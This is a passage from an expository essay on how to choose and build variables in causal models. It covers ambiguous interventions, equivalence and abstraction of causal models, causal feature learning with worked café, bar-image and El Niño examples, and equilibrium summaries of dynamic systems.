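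Spirtes doesn't think this argument extends to most causal research. A prediction about what happens when C changes and D doesn't is equally correct if the change is accidental, so it doesn't matter that nobody can produce it reliably. Most variables in social science also have no separate locations. Inflation and GDP aren't in different parts of a country, nor are intelligence and an authoritarian personality in different parts of a person. Researchers also often don't know which variable a law, drug or therapy changes. Spirtes imagines one drug that changes only LDL, and another that changes total cholesterol but leaves the difference between its two components alone. The first is a simple intervention on LDL, and the second on the total. In the pay example, a firm could easily adopt either a flat salary or a fixed base pay.

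*Phenomenological Causality* uses the available actions to define the direction of causation. In one example, a container holds red and blue balls, and someone can add or remove a red ball or convert a ball from one colour to the other. Adding a red ball changes only the number of red balls, while a conversion changes both numbers. The article treats conversion as an intervention on the number of blue balls, which then affects the number of red ones. LiNGAM, a causal discovery algorithm for linear systems with non-normal outside influences, would infer the same direction.

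But we could describe the container by the number of blue balls and the total number of balls. Adding a red ball then changes only the total, and a conversion changes only the number of blue balls, so there is no arrow between them. This has the same form as the pay example, with a = −1. The actions determine whether there is an arrow once we have chosen the variables, but they are compatible with either choice.

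We could add a rule that each basic action must change exactly one variable, which would favour the number of blue balls and the total as variables. But if the basic actions were adding a red ball and adding a blue ball, the same rule would favour the numbers of red and blue balls. So we would need to justify our list of basic actions, which is no easier than justifying a list of variables.

A related difficulty is deciding whether an action counts as an intervention. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that a causal model makes predictions about the world only once we determine which actions correspond to which interventions. For instance, an intervention on a treatment should change the treatment as intended without changing how the outcome depends on it. We can't check these requirements until we know which variables are the treatment and the outcome.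 If the firm fixes everyone's base pay, an analyst who uses total pay can say that this was not an intervention on pay, because total pay still depended on length of service. The result therefore can't show that the analyst chose the wrong variables.

The meaning of an intervention can depend on variables that it leaves unchanged. Spirtes gives an example with two independent yes-or-no variables, which we can picture as coins. Let C record whether the coins match. If we know C and one coin, we can work out the other, so C and either coin together describe the system completely. Making the coins match without changing the other variable means turning over the second coin if the variables are C and the first coin, and turning over the first if they are C and the second. If C is the only variable in the model, "make the coins match" is an ambiguous manipulation, and since the two coins are interchangeable,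 there is no natural way to choose which one to turn over.

### Can simplicity decide?

Some translations make the causal graph more complicated, which is a reason against them. A single arrow from A to B is simpler than a cycle between C and D, and Spirtes shows that it is also easier to discover from data.

But any acyclic linear system has a description with no arrows, which we get by setting B′ to zero. If fewer arrows always meant better variables, we would have to describe every such system by its outside influences, and nothing in our models would cause anything else. The definitions of the variables would still contain the causal knowledge. For example, to work out base pay from someone's total pay, a payroll clerk has to know that each year of service adds £2,000.

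If we also count complicated definitions against a set of variables, the result depends on which variables we start with, as it does with "green" and "grue". We can define base pay as pay minus a supplement for service, or pay as base pay plus that supplement. Someone who believes that some properties are more natural than others might still prefer one of these variables, but would need a reason from outside the equations.

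### When are two models equivalent?

*Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers, 2020) proposes a test for whether two models with different but overlapping sets of variables are equivalent. Suppose C causes E in one model, while in another C causes D and D causes E. If we care only about C and E, the extra step makes no difference, and Beckers wants the two models to count as equivalent. His definition requires them to agree on which changes in the shared variables can lead to which other changes, and on which values of those variables guarantee which other values.

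An earlier criterion, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, requires only that the models agree after every intervention on the variables they share. Beckers considers this too weak. In an example adapted from his, a lamp is lit if the mains supply is on or a backup generator is running, and the generator runs if it is enabled and the mains is off. In a simpler model, which omits whether the generator is running, the lamp is lit if the mains is on or the generator is enabled. The two models agree about the lamp however we set the mains and the enabling switch. But when both are on, they have matching roles in lighting the lamp in the simpler model, although the generator is actually idle. Beckers's definition separates the models because enabling the generator is enough to guarantee light only in the simpler one.

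Beckers's test is of little use for a translation, because the two pay models share only years of service and the two particle models share no variables. He leaves more general maps between variables to future work.

Otsuka and Saigo (2022), in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, compare models with different variables, provided that each variable has a finite number of values. They represent each causal link as a table of probabilities. A translation between two models must give the same answer whether we translate a cause and then calculate its effect, or calculate the effect and then translate it. Every arrow in the first graph must also correspond to an arrow in the second. The models are fully equivalent only if the translation is reversible for each variable separately, and Otsuka and Saigo prove that this happens only when one model's variables are a relabelling of the other's.

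Calling a coin's two sides 0 and 1 instead of heads and tails passes this test. Replacing the second coin with a record of whether the coins match fails, because that record depends on both coins. A version of the pay example with rounded figures would also fail, because nobody can work out an employee's base pay from total pay alone.

The strictness comes from Otsuka and Saigo's starting premise that two models of the same system must capture the same causal relations. This premise rules out a disappearing arrow, but it gives no reason to prefer the graph with the arrow to the one without it. Under it, the two pay models are also not equivalent, even though a clerk could use either one to calculate everything in the other.

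## How can causal variables be built from raw measurements?

A single pixel of a photograph, unlike years of service or pay, is rarely worth treating as a cause. Chalupka and colleagues proposed causal feature learning for such measurements. The method groups two detailed states together if setting either one has the same effect on a chosen outcome, so it could never produce an ambiguous variable like total cholesterol.

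### Grouping states by their effects

Suppose a café puts one of four signs in its window each day: a plain white sign, a plain grey sign, a picture of a cake or a picture of a pie. The signs are the micro-states, numbered i = 1 to 4, and each appears on a quarter of days. The target, T, is whether one regular customer comes in (T = 1) or walks past (T = 0). It rains (H = 1) on half of days, and the customer is more likely to come in when it rains. The owner tends to use the grey sign on wet days and the white one on dry days. A researcher has records of the signs and visits but not the weather, so H is a hidden confounder.

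| Sign | Chance of a visit if dry | Chance of a visit if wet | Share of the sign's days that are wet | Chance of a visit when we observe the sign | Chance of a visit when we set the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. White | 10% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 20% |
| 2. Grey | 10% | 30% | 75% | 25% | 20% |
| 3. Cake | 70% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 4. Pie | 70% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 80% |

The last two columns are different averages of the chances in dry and wet weather:

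- P(T = 1 | i) = Σ_h P(T = 1 | i, h) P(h | i)
- P(T = 1 | do(i)) = Σ_h P(T = 1 | i, h) P(h)

For the white sign, the first formula gives 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. The second formula, the usual correction for confounding, gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

The observational partition groups states that have the same P(T | i). Here it has three cells: white, grey, and the two pictures of food. The causal partition groups states that have the same P(T | do(i)). It coarsens the observational partition by merging white with grey, which leaves two cells, plain signs and pictures of food. The colour of a plain sign helps predict a visit only because it is a clue to the weather. The causal partition defines a new variable with two values, "food" and "no food", and this variable contains everything about the sign that affects the customer.

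Once the list of signs and the target are fixed, the causal partition is a matter of fact, but a different target can give a different partition. If T were whether the customer orders pie, the cake and the pie would probably belong in separate cells. In his doctoral thesis, *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (2017), Chalupka rejects the idea of one true set of variables for describing the world. He points out that people divide what they see into faces and objects, while an insect may have more use for brightness, edges and motion. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) develops a variant of the method for agents with particular goals.

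### Saving experiments

To find the causal partition by experiment alone, we would have to test every sign. If we knew the causal partition was a coarsening of the observational one, we could test just one sign from each observational cell, and so run three experiments instead of four. With millions of possible images, we could avoid a huge number of experiments this way.

The Causal Coarsening Theorem gives conditions under which this shortcut is almost always safe. It uses a third partition, the confounding partition, which groups states together if they are equally likely as each other for every value of H. In the café, the owner uses the white sign on 37.5% of dry days and 12.5% of wet ones, the grey sign on 12.5% and 37.5%, and each picture on 25% of both. The cake and the pie therefore share a cell, and the plain signs have one each. Chalupka proves a corrected form of the theorem,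 which covers all the probability distributions that have a given causal partition and a given confounding partition. In almost all of them, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational partition. (A partition counts as a coarsening of itself.) "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, like the points on a line drawn across a square.

We get an exception if we change how the customer reacts to the grey sign. Suppose it puts the customer off, and the chance of a visit is 0% on dry days and 20% on wet ones. The observed chance is then 0.25 × 0% + 0.75 × 20% = 15%, the same as for the white sign. But if we set the signs ourselves, the chance is 10% with grey and 20% with white. The grey sign's bad effect and its association with rain cancel out exactly, so the observational partition merges two signs that the causal partition keeps apart. Someone who relied on the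 observational partition and tested only the white sign would wrongly conclude that the grey one works equally well.

Such a cancellation is fragile. Let r be the share of days that are wet, and keep the customer's reactions and the owner's habits in each kind of weather as they are. The observed chances of a visit are:

- P(T = 1 | white) = 0.3 / (3 − 2r)
- P(T = 1 | grey) = 0.6r / (1 + 2r)

Setting these equal and simplifying gives (r − ½)² = 0, so the signs match only if exactly half of days are wet. If 30% were wet, the observed chances would be 12.5% and 11.25%, and we could detect the difference with enough data.

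The general proof has the same form. For any two states with different effects, the condition that they look the same in observational data is a polynomial equation in the probabilities of H. Chalupka shows that the polynomial isn't zero everywhere, so the equation's solutions have measure zero. There are only finitely many pairs of states, so the exceptions for all the pairs together still have measure zero. He then extends the result to every set of reactions and habits that fits the two given partitions. The approach comes from an earlier proof that almost all distributions that fit a causal graph are faithful to it.

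The theorem in the original article was wrong. According to it, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational partition for almost all distributions with a given observational partition. In the café example, suppose the observed chance of a visit is 15% with either plain sign, and the other figures for the white sign are those in the table. The customer's chances of visiting with the grey sign could then be any pair, a on dry days and b on wet ones, for which 0.25a + 0.75b = 15%. Only one such pair, a = 30% and b = 10%, makes the grey sign as effective as the white one when we set it. All the other pairs are exceptions to the theorem, so it fails in almost every case. Chalupka credits Jiji Zhang with pointing out an error in the earlier version.

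The corrected theorem relies on a stronger assumption than it may seem to. The theorem excludes one kind of coincidence because it has measure zero. But if we treat every combination of probabilities as equally possible, two different signs having exactly the same effect is also a coincidence of measure zero, and the method depends on such matches. Chalupka acknowledges this and replies that the method assumes causal macro-variables exist in nature. If the customer never notices the colour of a sign, there is a reason why white and grey have equal effects, but no comparable reason for a bad sign and bad weather to balance exactly. This is plausible, but observational data can't confirm it, because two signs with the same observed chance of a visit might be alike in every respect or might just happen to match.

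### Bars and digits

With images as the micro-states, Chalupka and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Group the images in an observational dataset by P(T | i).
2. Take one image from each group and estimate P(T | do(i)) by experiment. If T is the firing of a neuron, this could mean showing the image many times in a laboratory and counting how often the neuron fires.
3. Assign the result to every image in the same group.
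4. Train a neural network on these results, so that it can predict the effects of new images.

The procedure assumes that T happens after the image appears and is not itself part of the image.

They tested it on simulated black-and-white images containing bars. One hidden coin toss determines whether an image has a vertical bar, and another whether it has a horizontal bar. The target, which we can think of as a neuron firing, depends on the horizontal bar and on the first coin. In the observational data, the neuron fires for none of the images without bars, a third of those with only a vertical bar, two thirds of those with only a horizontal bar, and all of those with both. These four rates define four observational cells. If a researcher draws the bars instead, the chance of firing is 83% with a horizontal bar and 17% without one, and the vertical bar makes no difference.

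The article calls the variable defined by the causal partition the visual cause, C. A second variable, the spurious correlate S, labels the observational cells within each causal cell. Here C records whether there is a horizontal bar, and S can record whether there is a vertical one. Together they capture, as compactly as possible, all the information in the image that helps predict T. C can still be misleading on its own. If the café owner used only the white sign and the cake, and preferred the cake on wet days, the two partitions would be identical and there would be no spurious correlate, but the cake would still look more effective than it is.

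To intervene on C, a researcher must change the image so that C changes but S does not. But the numbering behind S is arbitrary, so we could number the cells so that S records whether the image has exactly one bar. Adding a horizontal bar to a blank image while holding S fixed would then require adding a vertical bar as well. Making two coins match poses the same difficulty. The choice of numbering doesn't affect predictions about the neuron, because every image with a horizontal bar has the same effect on it.

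Chalupka and colleagues also train a manipulator function, which takes an image and finds the most similar image that has a different effect. In each round of training, the neural network alters a batch of images, the researchers check whether the changes worked, and the network learns from the results. In the test with bars, about 40% of the alterations failed in the first round and about 6% after twenty rounds. The trained network added or removed horizontal bars and ignored vertical ones. Which image is most similar depends on the distance measure, a choice that Chalupka and colleagues describe as crucial. They used the Euclidean distance between pixel values.

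A second experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset in machine learning. The target was whether a person would recognise a particular digit, such as a 7. For each of the ten digits, the researchers trained a network on 5,000 images, half of which showed that digit. Each network then altered 1,000 images, either changing its digit into something else or changing other digits into it. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at each altered image, and the majority decided its label. Each round took 200 people. The networks improved with each round, but they also made bigger changes, because turning one digit convincingly into another means altering whole strokes.

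MNIST labels come from people looking at images, so there was no confounding to remove. The experiment tested whether the networks could alter images in ways that matter to people, not whether the method could separate causes from correlations. Chalupka and colleagues suggest that this training might also protect networks against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool them.

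### Finding causes and effects together

In the examples so far, someone had already chosen a simple target. Often the effect is as detailed as the cause, as when a picture produces activity in a hundred neurons. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt extended the method to such cases in 2016. The rule for causes stays the same, and a matching rule groups the effects. Two detailed outcomes y₁ and y₂ belong together if, for every detailed cause x:

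P(y₁ | do(x)) = P(y₂ | do(x))

This condition is strict. If one pattern of brain activity is twice as likely as another whatever the picture, the rule separates them even though they are equally informative about the picture. The last step of one of Chalupka's algorithms rescales the probabilities before comparing groups, so in practice it would merge such patterns.

His thesis illustrates the method with an imaginary study of colour and sweating. The micro-variables are the main hue of a person's surroundings, measured as an angle on the colour wheel, and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with sweat. Red surroundings raise conductance. Latitude is a hidden confounder, because living near the equator also raises conductance and goes with warmer colours. From simulated observations, the algorithm divided the colour wheel into quarters and conductance into above and below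 average. Conductance was above average for everyone in the first quarter, a third of people in the second, nobody in the third and four fifths in the fourth.

The next step was to test one hue from each quarter in 25 simulated experiments per hue. Conductance was above average in 22, 1, 6 and 23 of them, respectively. The algorithm therefore merged the four quarters into two groups, red (the first and fourth) and not red. The true probability of above-average conductance is 83% for the reds and 10% for the other hues.

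The results 1 and 6 came from the same true probability, which shows why a program can't require exact equality. Chalupka's algorithm merges two groups if their results differ by less than a threshold, which the researcher has to choose. The researcher must also suggest how many groups to look for at first. Chalupka recommends asking for slightly too many and letting the algorithm merge the surplus. When he asked for six groups of hues and six of conductance levels, the algorithm reduced the hues to the correct four groups and the conductance levels to three, the correct two and a small extra group at the boundary between them.

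A larger simulation involved 100 neurons. A horizontal bar in an image had an 80% chance of making half of them produce a pulse of activity, and a vertical bar had an 80% chance of making the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm. The other half did not respond to the image, and fired rhythmically half the time for unrelated reasons. Chalupka generated 10,000 images, a quarter with each combination of bars, and shuffled the order of the neurons in the recordings to make the patterns hard to see. The algorithm recovered the groups of images and responses he built into the simulation, despite the unrelated rhythm. There was no confounding in this test, and the simulated experimenter chose every image.

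The resulting cause has four values, one for each combination of bars, and so does the effect. But it is clearer to say that horizontal bars cause pulses and vertical bars cause rhythms. Chalupka calls these simpler pairs subsidiary variables, and allows a pair only if it avoids ambiguous manipulations. "Vertical bar" can't be a subsidiary cause of the pulse, for example, because the probability of a pulse after drawing a vertical bar is 80% if there is also a horizontal bar and zero if there isn't. His algorithm finds subsidiary variables by trying every way of merging the effects, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of effects grows.

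### El Niño

*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) applied causal feature learning to real measurements. El Niño is a recurring weather pattern in which the surface of the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration defines El Niño as a three-month average surface temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in a region called Niño 3.4. The researchers argued that if El Niño is a real phenomenon and not just a convention, an algorithm should be able to find it without being given the definition.

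The researchers used 13,140 pairs of maps of the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. Each pair showed the east–west wind and the sea surface temperature, averaged over the same week, on a grid of 9 by 55 points. Because it is very hard to estimate probabilities for whole maps, they trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and grouped winds that led to similar predictions. They then grouped the temperature maps by how common similar maps were under each group of winds. The first step is a shortcut that could wrongly group winds that produce the same average temperatures but different amounts of variation. The researchers thought this a smaller risk than estimating the full probabilities badly.

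The researchers asked for four groups of winds and four of temperatures, and chose names for the groups afterwards. The table shows roughly how often each temperature state occurred with each wind state.

| Wind, compared with average | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| More westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| More easterly north of the equator | 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
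| More easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The state named El Niño occurred only with stronger westerly winds at the equator, which climate scientists already associate with the causes of El Niño. About 75% of the maps in this state were more than 0.5°C above normal in the Niño 3.4 region, and about 25% were more than 1.5°C above, the threshold for a strong event. In the La Niña state, about 85% of the maps were more than 0.5°C below normal and about half were more than 1.5°C below. These percentages measure how many of the maps in each state fit its name, not what share of all El Niño weeks the algorithm found.

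Simpler methods did worse. The researchers used k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items, to sort the temperature maps alone into between 4 and 16 groups. It never identified El Niño or La Niña more precisely than causal feature learning did, and even with many more groups it had trouble matching the precision that causal feature learning achieved with four. Clustering the wind and temperature maps together didn't find El Niño. Clustering algorithms group maps that resemble each other, and the most obvious resemblances may have nothing to do with how wind relates to temperature. For example, if wind and temperature were unrelated but each came in two distinct types, clustering the pairs would find four groups, while causal feature learning should find only one group of winds.

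The researchers admit that their choice of four groups was rather arbitrary, and they repeated the analysis with every number from 2 to 16. Two or three groups were too few to pick out El Niño and La Niña. With more groups, the algorithm still found both but divided them into smaller, purer subgroups. As another check, the researchers paired each wind map with the temperature map from a random week. As expected, all four wind groups then had almost the same distribution of temperatures, so they were in effect one group. The temperature maps still fell into three or four groups, because some kinds of map are more common than others, but none of the groups corresponded to El Niño.

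The study gives good evidence that El Niño is a feature of the relation between wind and sea temperature, and not just of how we draw temperature maps. The evidence that the study's groups are causal is much weaker. All the data were observational, so the algorithm found the observational partition, and nobody ran the experiments needed to make it causal. The researchers also point out that wind and temperature affect each other, while their theorems apply only to systems without feedback. They still write that the theorem guarantees that winds in the same group have the same effect on temperature. That is too strong, given the feedback and the exceptions that even the corrected theorem allows. They propose changing the winds in a detailed climate model to see whether El Niño becomes more likely, which would be a direct test if the model is accurate.

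### Software and social science

Researchers can now use the method without writing their own code, through CFL, a Python package that Jenna Kahn and Iman Wahle designed. It builds macro-variables from detailed data, and its documentation includes tutorials and example datasets. CFL's *What is Causal Feature Learning?* describes the resulting groups as a small number of states that researchers can use to test causal hypotheses. This accurately describes what the method can offer when the data are only observational.

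Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, apply the method to data on a job-training programme, voting and redlining (denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods). They want to know whether categories such as race and gender can serve as macro-variables, since each combines many finer-grained characteristics. They report that the method reliably reduces the number of variables while still detecting differences in how groups respond to a treatment.

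Chalupka's theorem covers only discrete variables, but many outcomes in social science, such as income, are continuous. Huang and colleagues divide the outcome into intervals and group two detailed states together if each interval has the same probability under both. The theorem then applies, but the groups depend on where the researcher puts the boundaries. If the only boundary is an income of £20,000, two training programmes that lift the same share of people above it count as equivalent, even if one of them leads to much better-paid jobs.

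Huang and colleagues also warn that the causal partition may be useless. If every detailed state has a slightly different effect, each state gets its own cell and the method simplifies nothing. They propose a looser standard, under which any sufficiently large part of a group must have roughly the same average effect as the whole group. They argue that such groupings always exist, but the theorem they use, which is about dividing large networks into regular parts, applies only to networks that are large enough and have no unusually dense or sparse parts. A group that meets the standard can also contain a few people for whom the effect is very different. Their argument uses observed probabilities rather than the results of interventions, so a grouping that meets the standard could still reflect confounding.

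## When does one causal model summarise another exactly?

Causal feature learning builds one cause and one effect at a time. In a larger model, many variables are both causes and effects, and a summary must correctly predict the effects of many different interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* defines the conditions under which a summary does this for all of them. One of its examples is a litre of gas, which contains about 10²² molecules. We usually reason only about the gas's temperature and pressure, and statistical physics explains why that works. Other summaries, such as the average activity of a brain region, often have no comparable theory to justify them.

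### A list of allowed interventions

A causal model in this framework has three parts: a set of equations, a probability distribution for the outside influences, and a set of allowed interventions. The third part is unusual. In Pearl's models we can set any variable to any value, but here the modeller lists the interventions the model is meant to cover.

The article's example is a room with two light bulbs and a window. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is lit, and L records whether there is light in the room:

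- B₁ = E₁
- B₂ = E₂
- L = 1 if B₁, B₂ or E₃ is 1, and 0 otherwise

E₃ stands for daylight. Each of the three outside influences equals 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The person intervening can remove bulbs but has no curtains and can't reach the light switch, so the allowed interventions are to do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both.

These interventions have an order. One comes before another if the second makes every setting the first makes, and possibly more. Removing the first bulb comes before removing both, because we can remove the first and then also remove the second. Removing only the first bulb and removing only the second have no order between them, so the order is called a partial order.

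The framework also permits feedback and correlated outside influences, as long as the equations have exactly one solution after every allowed intervention.

### Two routes to the same answer

Let X be the detailed model and Y the summary. An abstraction map, τ, takes each state of X to a state of Y, as when we calculate a gas's temperature from the motions of its molecules. An intervention map, ω, takes each allowed intervention on X to an allowed intervention on Y. Y is an exact transformation of X if there is a suitable ω such that, for every allowed intervention i:

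τ(P_X^do(i)) = P_Y^do(ω(i))

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) require two procedures to give the same result. In the first, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result, giving each summary state the total probability of the detailed states it summarises. In the second, we translate the intervention into the summary model and carry it out there. Ambiguous variables such as total cholesterol fail this test.

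A suitable ω must be surjective, meaning that every allowed intervention on the summary corresponds to at least one on the detailed model. So if we know how to carry out the detailed interventions, we also know how to carry out those in the summary. ω must also preserve order, so that if i comes before j, ω(i) comes before ω(j) or is the same intervention.

To see why order matters, we can turn one of the article's abstract examples into a story about an investor. Her shares gain or lose an amount X₁, and she has a hedge that always pays exactly X₂ = −X₁. Her income is X₃ = X₁ + X₂ plus other earnings. In the summary model, the net gain Y₁ varies as the shares do, and income is Y₁ plus other earnings. The probabilities in the two models agree if we match the interventions like this:

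| In the detailed model | In the summary model |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | do(Y₁ = 0) |
| Cancel the hedge | Do nothing |
| Give up both the shares and the hedge | do(Y₁ = 0) |

But anyone who relied on this summary would think that somebody was already holding the net gain at zero and that cancelling the hedge was not an intervention.

Requiring "do nothing" in the detailed model to correspond to "do nothing" in the summary would exclude this case, but not another of the article's examples. Suppose the investor has a bond that always pays £1 and shares that pay a varying amount. If she sells the shares, her gain is £1, and if she then sells the bond too, it is zero. The second sale adds to the first, but the corresponding interventions in the summary, do(Y₁ = 1) and do(Y₁ = 0), contradict each other. A map that preserves order prevents this, because whenever we can add a second intervention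 to a first in the detailed model, we can do the same in the summary.

Order doesn't have to carry over in the other direction. If it did, no two detailed interventions could correspond to the same one in the summary, and the summary could hardly be simpler than the original.

Exact transformations also compose. If Y is an exact transformation of X, and Z is one of Y, then:

τ₂(τ₁(P_X^do(i))) = τ₂(P_Y^do(ω₁(i))) = P_Z^do(ω₂(ω₁(i)))

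Each step applies the definition once, and the combined intervention map is still surjective and order-preserving. We can therefore summarise a system in stages and check each stage separately. A post on the forum LessWrong, *but where do the variables of my causal model come from*, applies this to LDL, which is a summary of many arrangements of atoms. We can trust LDL as a variable if its model is an exact transformation of a physical model we already trust. The post suggests that such chains end in physics or, for a computer program, in the computation itself. Rubenstein and colleagues offer only a test of whether two models are consistent. They don't name an end point, and they deny that any model is the "correct" one.

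### Leaving variables out

The simplest way to summarise a model is to drop some of its variables. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that we can always drop a variable that affects nothing else in the model. In a model without cycles, we can also drop any variable that no allowed intervention sets, if we first substitute its equation into the equations of its effects. So the model of the gas grill can omit the gas level, as long as people change it only by turning the knob.

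The light bulb example shows why the proviso matters. If we drop B₂ from the model, the second bulb and the daylight merge into a single outside influence, which lights the room 75% of the time. With the first bulb removed, both models give a 75% chance of light. But with both bulbs removed, the true chance of light is 50%, and no intervention on B₁ or L in the smaller model gives that result.

If a model omits a common cause, the outside influences on that cause's effects are correlated. In the storm example, a model with only the barometer and the storm can be exact if nobody changes the air pressure. This model has no arrow between the two variables, but the outside influences on them must be correlated, so the framework has to allow such correlations.

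### Averages

Suppose two heaters warm a hall. W₁ and W₂ are their power in kilowatts, Z is the rise in temperature, and F covers everything else that affects it, such as draughts. If each kilowatt adds c degrees, whichever heater supplies it, and W̄ is the mean of W₁ and W₂, then:

Z = c(W₁ + W₂) + F = 2cW̄ + F

With c = 3, each extra kilowatt of mean power adds 6°C. Suppose the allowed interventions are doing nothing, setting both heaters, setting the temperature, or setting all three. Running the heaters at 2 and 0 kW, 1 and 1 kW, or 0 and 2 kW gives the same mean of 1 kW and the same rise of 6°C plus F. The equation also holds when nobody intervenes, and setting the temperature doesn't affect the heaters in either model, so the summary is exact.

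Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version for n causes and m effects in a linear model. It requires every cause to have the same total effect, a, when we add up its effects on all the outcomes. The averages then satisfy:

Z̄ = (an/m)W̄ + F̄

(The original article mistakenly gives the coefficient as a/m, which Beckers and Halpern correct in their restatement.) The causes don't need to have the same effect on each outcome. If one heater warms the hall by 5°C per kilowatt and the kitchen by 1°C, while another warms them by 2°C and 4°C, both have a total effect of 6°C per kilowatt. Mean power then predicts the mean temperature of the two rooms, but not the temperature of either one.

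Now suppose we move the first heater closer to the thermometer, so that Z = 4W₁ + 2W₂ + F. Running the heaters at 2 and 0 kW adds 8°C, while running them at 0 and 2 kW adds only 4°C. Both interventions fix the mean at 1 kW and let the temperature vary with the draughts, so the only intervention in the summary that could match either is do(W̄ = 1). It can't match both, because they have different effects on the temperature, so the summary isn't exact. Zhu and colleagues use an example of the same form and point out that we should normally expect unequal weights.

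We can rescue the summary by allowing fewer interventions. If a single dial sets both heaters to the same power, then Z = 6W̄ + F after every use of the dial. But we also have to check what happens when nobody touches it. If the heaters were running at different powers, E₁ and E₂, the temperature was:

Z = 6W̄ + (E₁ − E₂) + F

The extra term is zero if the heaters were already running at equal power. Otherwise, we would generally have to remove "do nothing" from the allowed interventions, which is a serious limitation because observational data come from undisturbed systems.

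The answer changes if we restrict the interventions differently. If the second heater always stays off when we intervene, a mean of 1 kW requires 2 kW from the first heater, which adds 8°C. For the last two rows of the table, we have removed "do nothing" from the set of interventions.

| Degrees per kW from each heater | What we may set | Can a model with mean power be exact? | Effect of one more kW of mean power |
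|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Both heaters, to any powers | Yes | 6°C |
| 3 and 3 | One heater, while the other varies | No | – |
| 4 and 2 | Both heaters, to any powers | No | – |
| 4 and 2 | Both heaters, to the same power | Yes | 6°C |
| 4 and 2 | Both heaters, with the second always off | Yes | 8°C |

In the second row, the weights are equal but the mean still varies after we set one heater, so nothing in the summary corresponds to what we did. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example with 99 voters in three groups of 33. A campaign can run either or both of two advertisements, which affect everyone in a group the same way. The number of votes from each group is a good summary if the campaign can choose only which advertisements to run. If we could also change one person's vote, it would be unclear what that change meant in a model that contains only group totals.

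### Processes that settle down

A model can also summarise a process over time by its final state. Suppose two hotels adjust their prices every week. Hotel A charges half of what B charged last week plus £60, and B charges half of what A charged last week plus £30. From any starting prices, they approach £100 and £80. We can describe these final prices with two equations:

- a = b/2 + 60
- b = a/2 + 30

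The detailed graph has no cycles, since every arrow runs from one week to the next, but the summary has one because each price depends on the other. Rubenstein and colleagues use this kind of example to explain what a cycle in a causal graph can mean. If A keeps its price at £120, B's price approaches £90. Setting a to 120 in the summary also gives £90, so we can find the effect of the intervention either by waiting for the prices to settle or by solving the equilibrium equations.

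Their theorem covers linear processes in which differences between starting points shrink at every step and the outside influences stay constant over time. If Aᵢⱼ is the effect of variable j on variable i one step later, the equilibrium model is:

Yᵢ = (Σ_{j≠i} AᵢⱼYⱼ + Fᵢ) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ)

The denominator accounts for a variable's effect on its own later values. The allowed interventions hold a variable at one value permanently. If hotel A instead alternated between £120 and £80 for ever, B's price would never settle, so there would be no equilibrium to describe.

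Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2014), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, had proved a similar result for systems that change continuously. They point out that we need to remember which variable each equilibrium equation came from. We could rearrange the hotels' equations as b = 2a − 120 and a = 2b − 60, which have the same solution, £100 and £80. But if we treated these as causal equations and set a to 120, we would predict that B charges £120 instead of the correct £90.

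One of their examples is a row of weights joined by springs between two walls. If the springs are identical, each weight comes to rest midway between its neighbours, and if we hold one weight in a new place, the others settle around it. Friction affects how long this takes but not where the weights end up, so the summary leaves friction out. Some systems never settle, such as the standard Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, in which the numbers of wolves and rabbits rise and fall indefinitely.

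Other systems settle, but in a place that depends on where they started. In the basic enzyme reaction, an enzyme binds to a substance to form a complex, which then releases a product and the free enzyme. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, study a version in which the substance flows in and the product flows out. They prove that no structural causal model of the four final concentrations can describe this reaction completely:

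1. If we hold any three concentrations fixed, the fourth settles at a value that depends only on those three. These cases determine all four equations, and the starting amounts appear in none of them.
2. When nobody intervenes, the final concentrations do depend on the starting amounts, because the reaction neither creates nor destroys enzyme.
3. The four equations therefore have several solutions, and nothing in the model determines which one occurs.

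We can limit the interventions, or accept a model without a unique equilibrium. Blom and colleagues propose a third option, a model that specifies the interventions under which each equation still holds. For example, the total of free and bound enzyme stays constant unless someone sets the concentration of either. Such models did not yet have an intuitive graph when they wrote. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026) extends research on graphs for equilibrium systems to cases with confounding.

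Holding a variable fixed can require a different causal model from letting it vary, as Weinberger argues in *Intervening and Letting Go*. If a bath's tap runs at 10 litres a minute and its drain removes 1 litre a minute for each centimetre of depth, the water settles at 10 cm. If we halve the size of the drain, the water settles at 20 cm and the outflow is still 10 litres a minute, so in equilibrium the tap determines the outflow. But if we keep the depth at 5 cm by adding or removing water, the outflow depends on the depth and the drain, not on the tap. The equilibrium model therefore mispredicts the outflow when we set the depth. Weinberger concludes that a causal model can be adequate even if it systematically mispredicts the results of intervening on one of its variables. In the framework of exact transformations, the equilibrium model can still be exact if setting the depth is not on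 the list of interventions.

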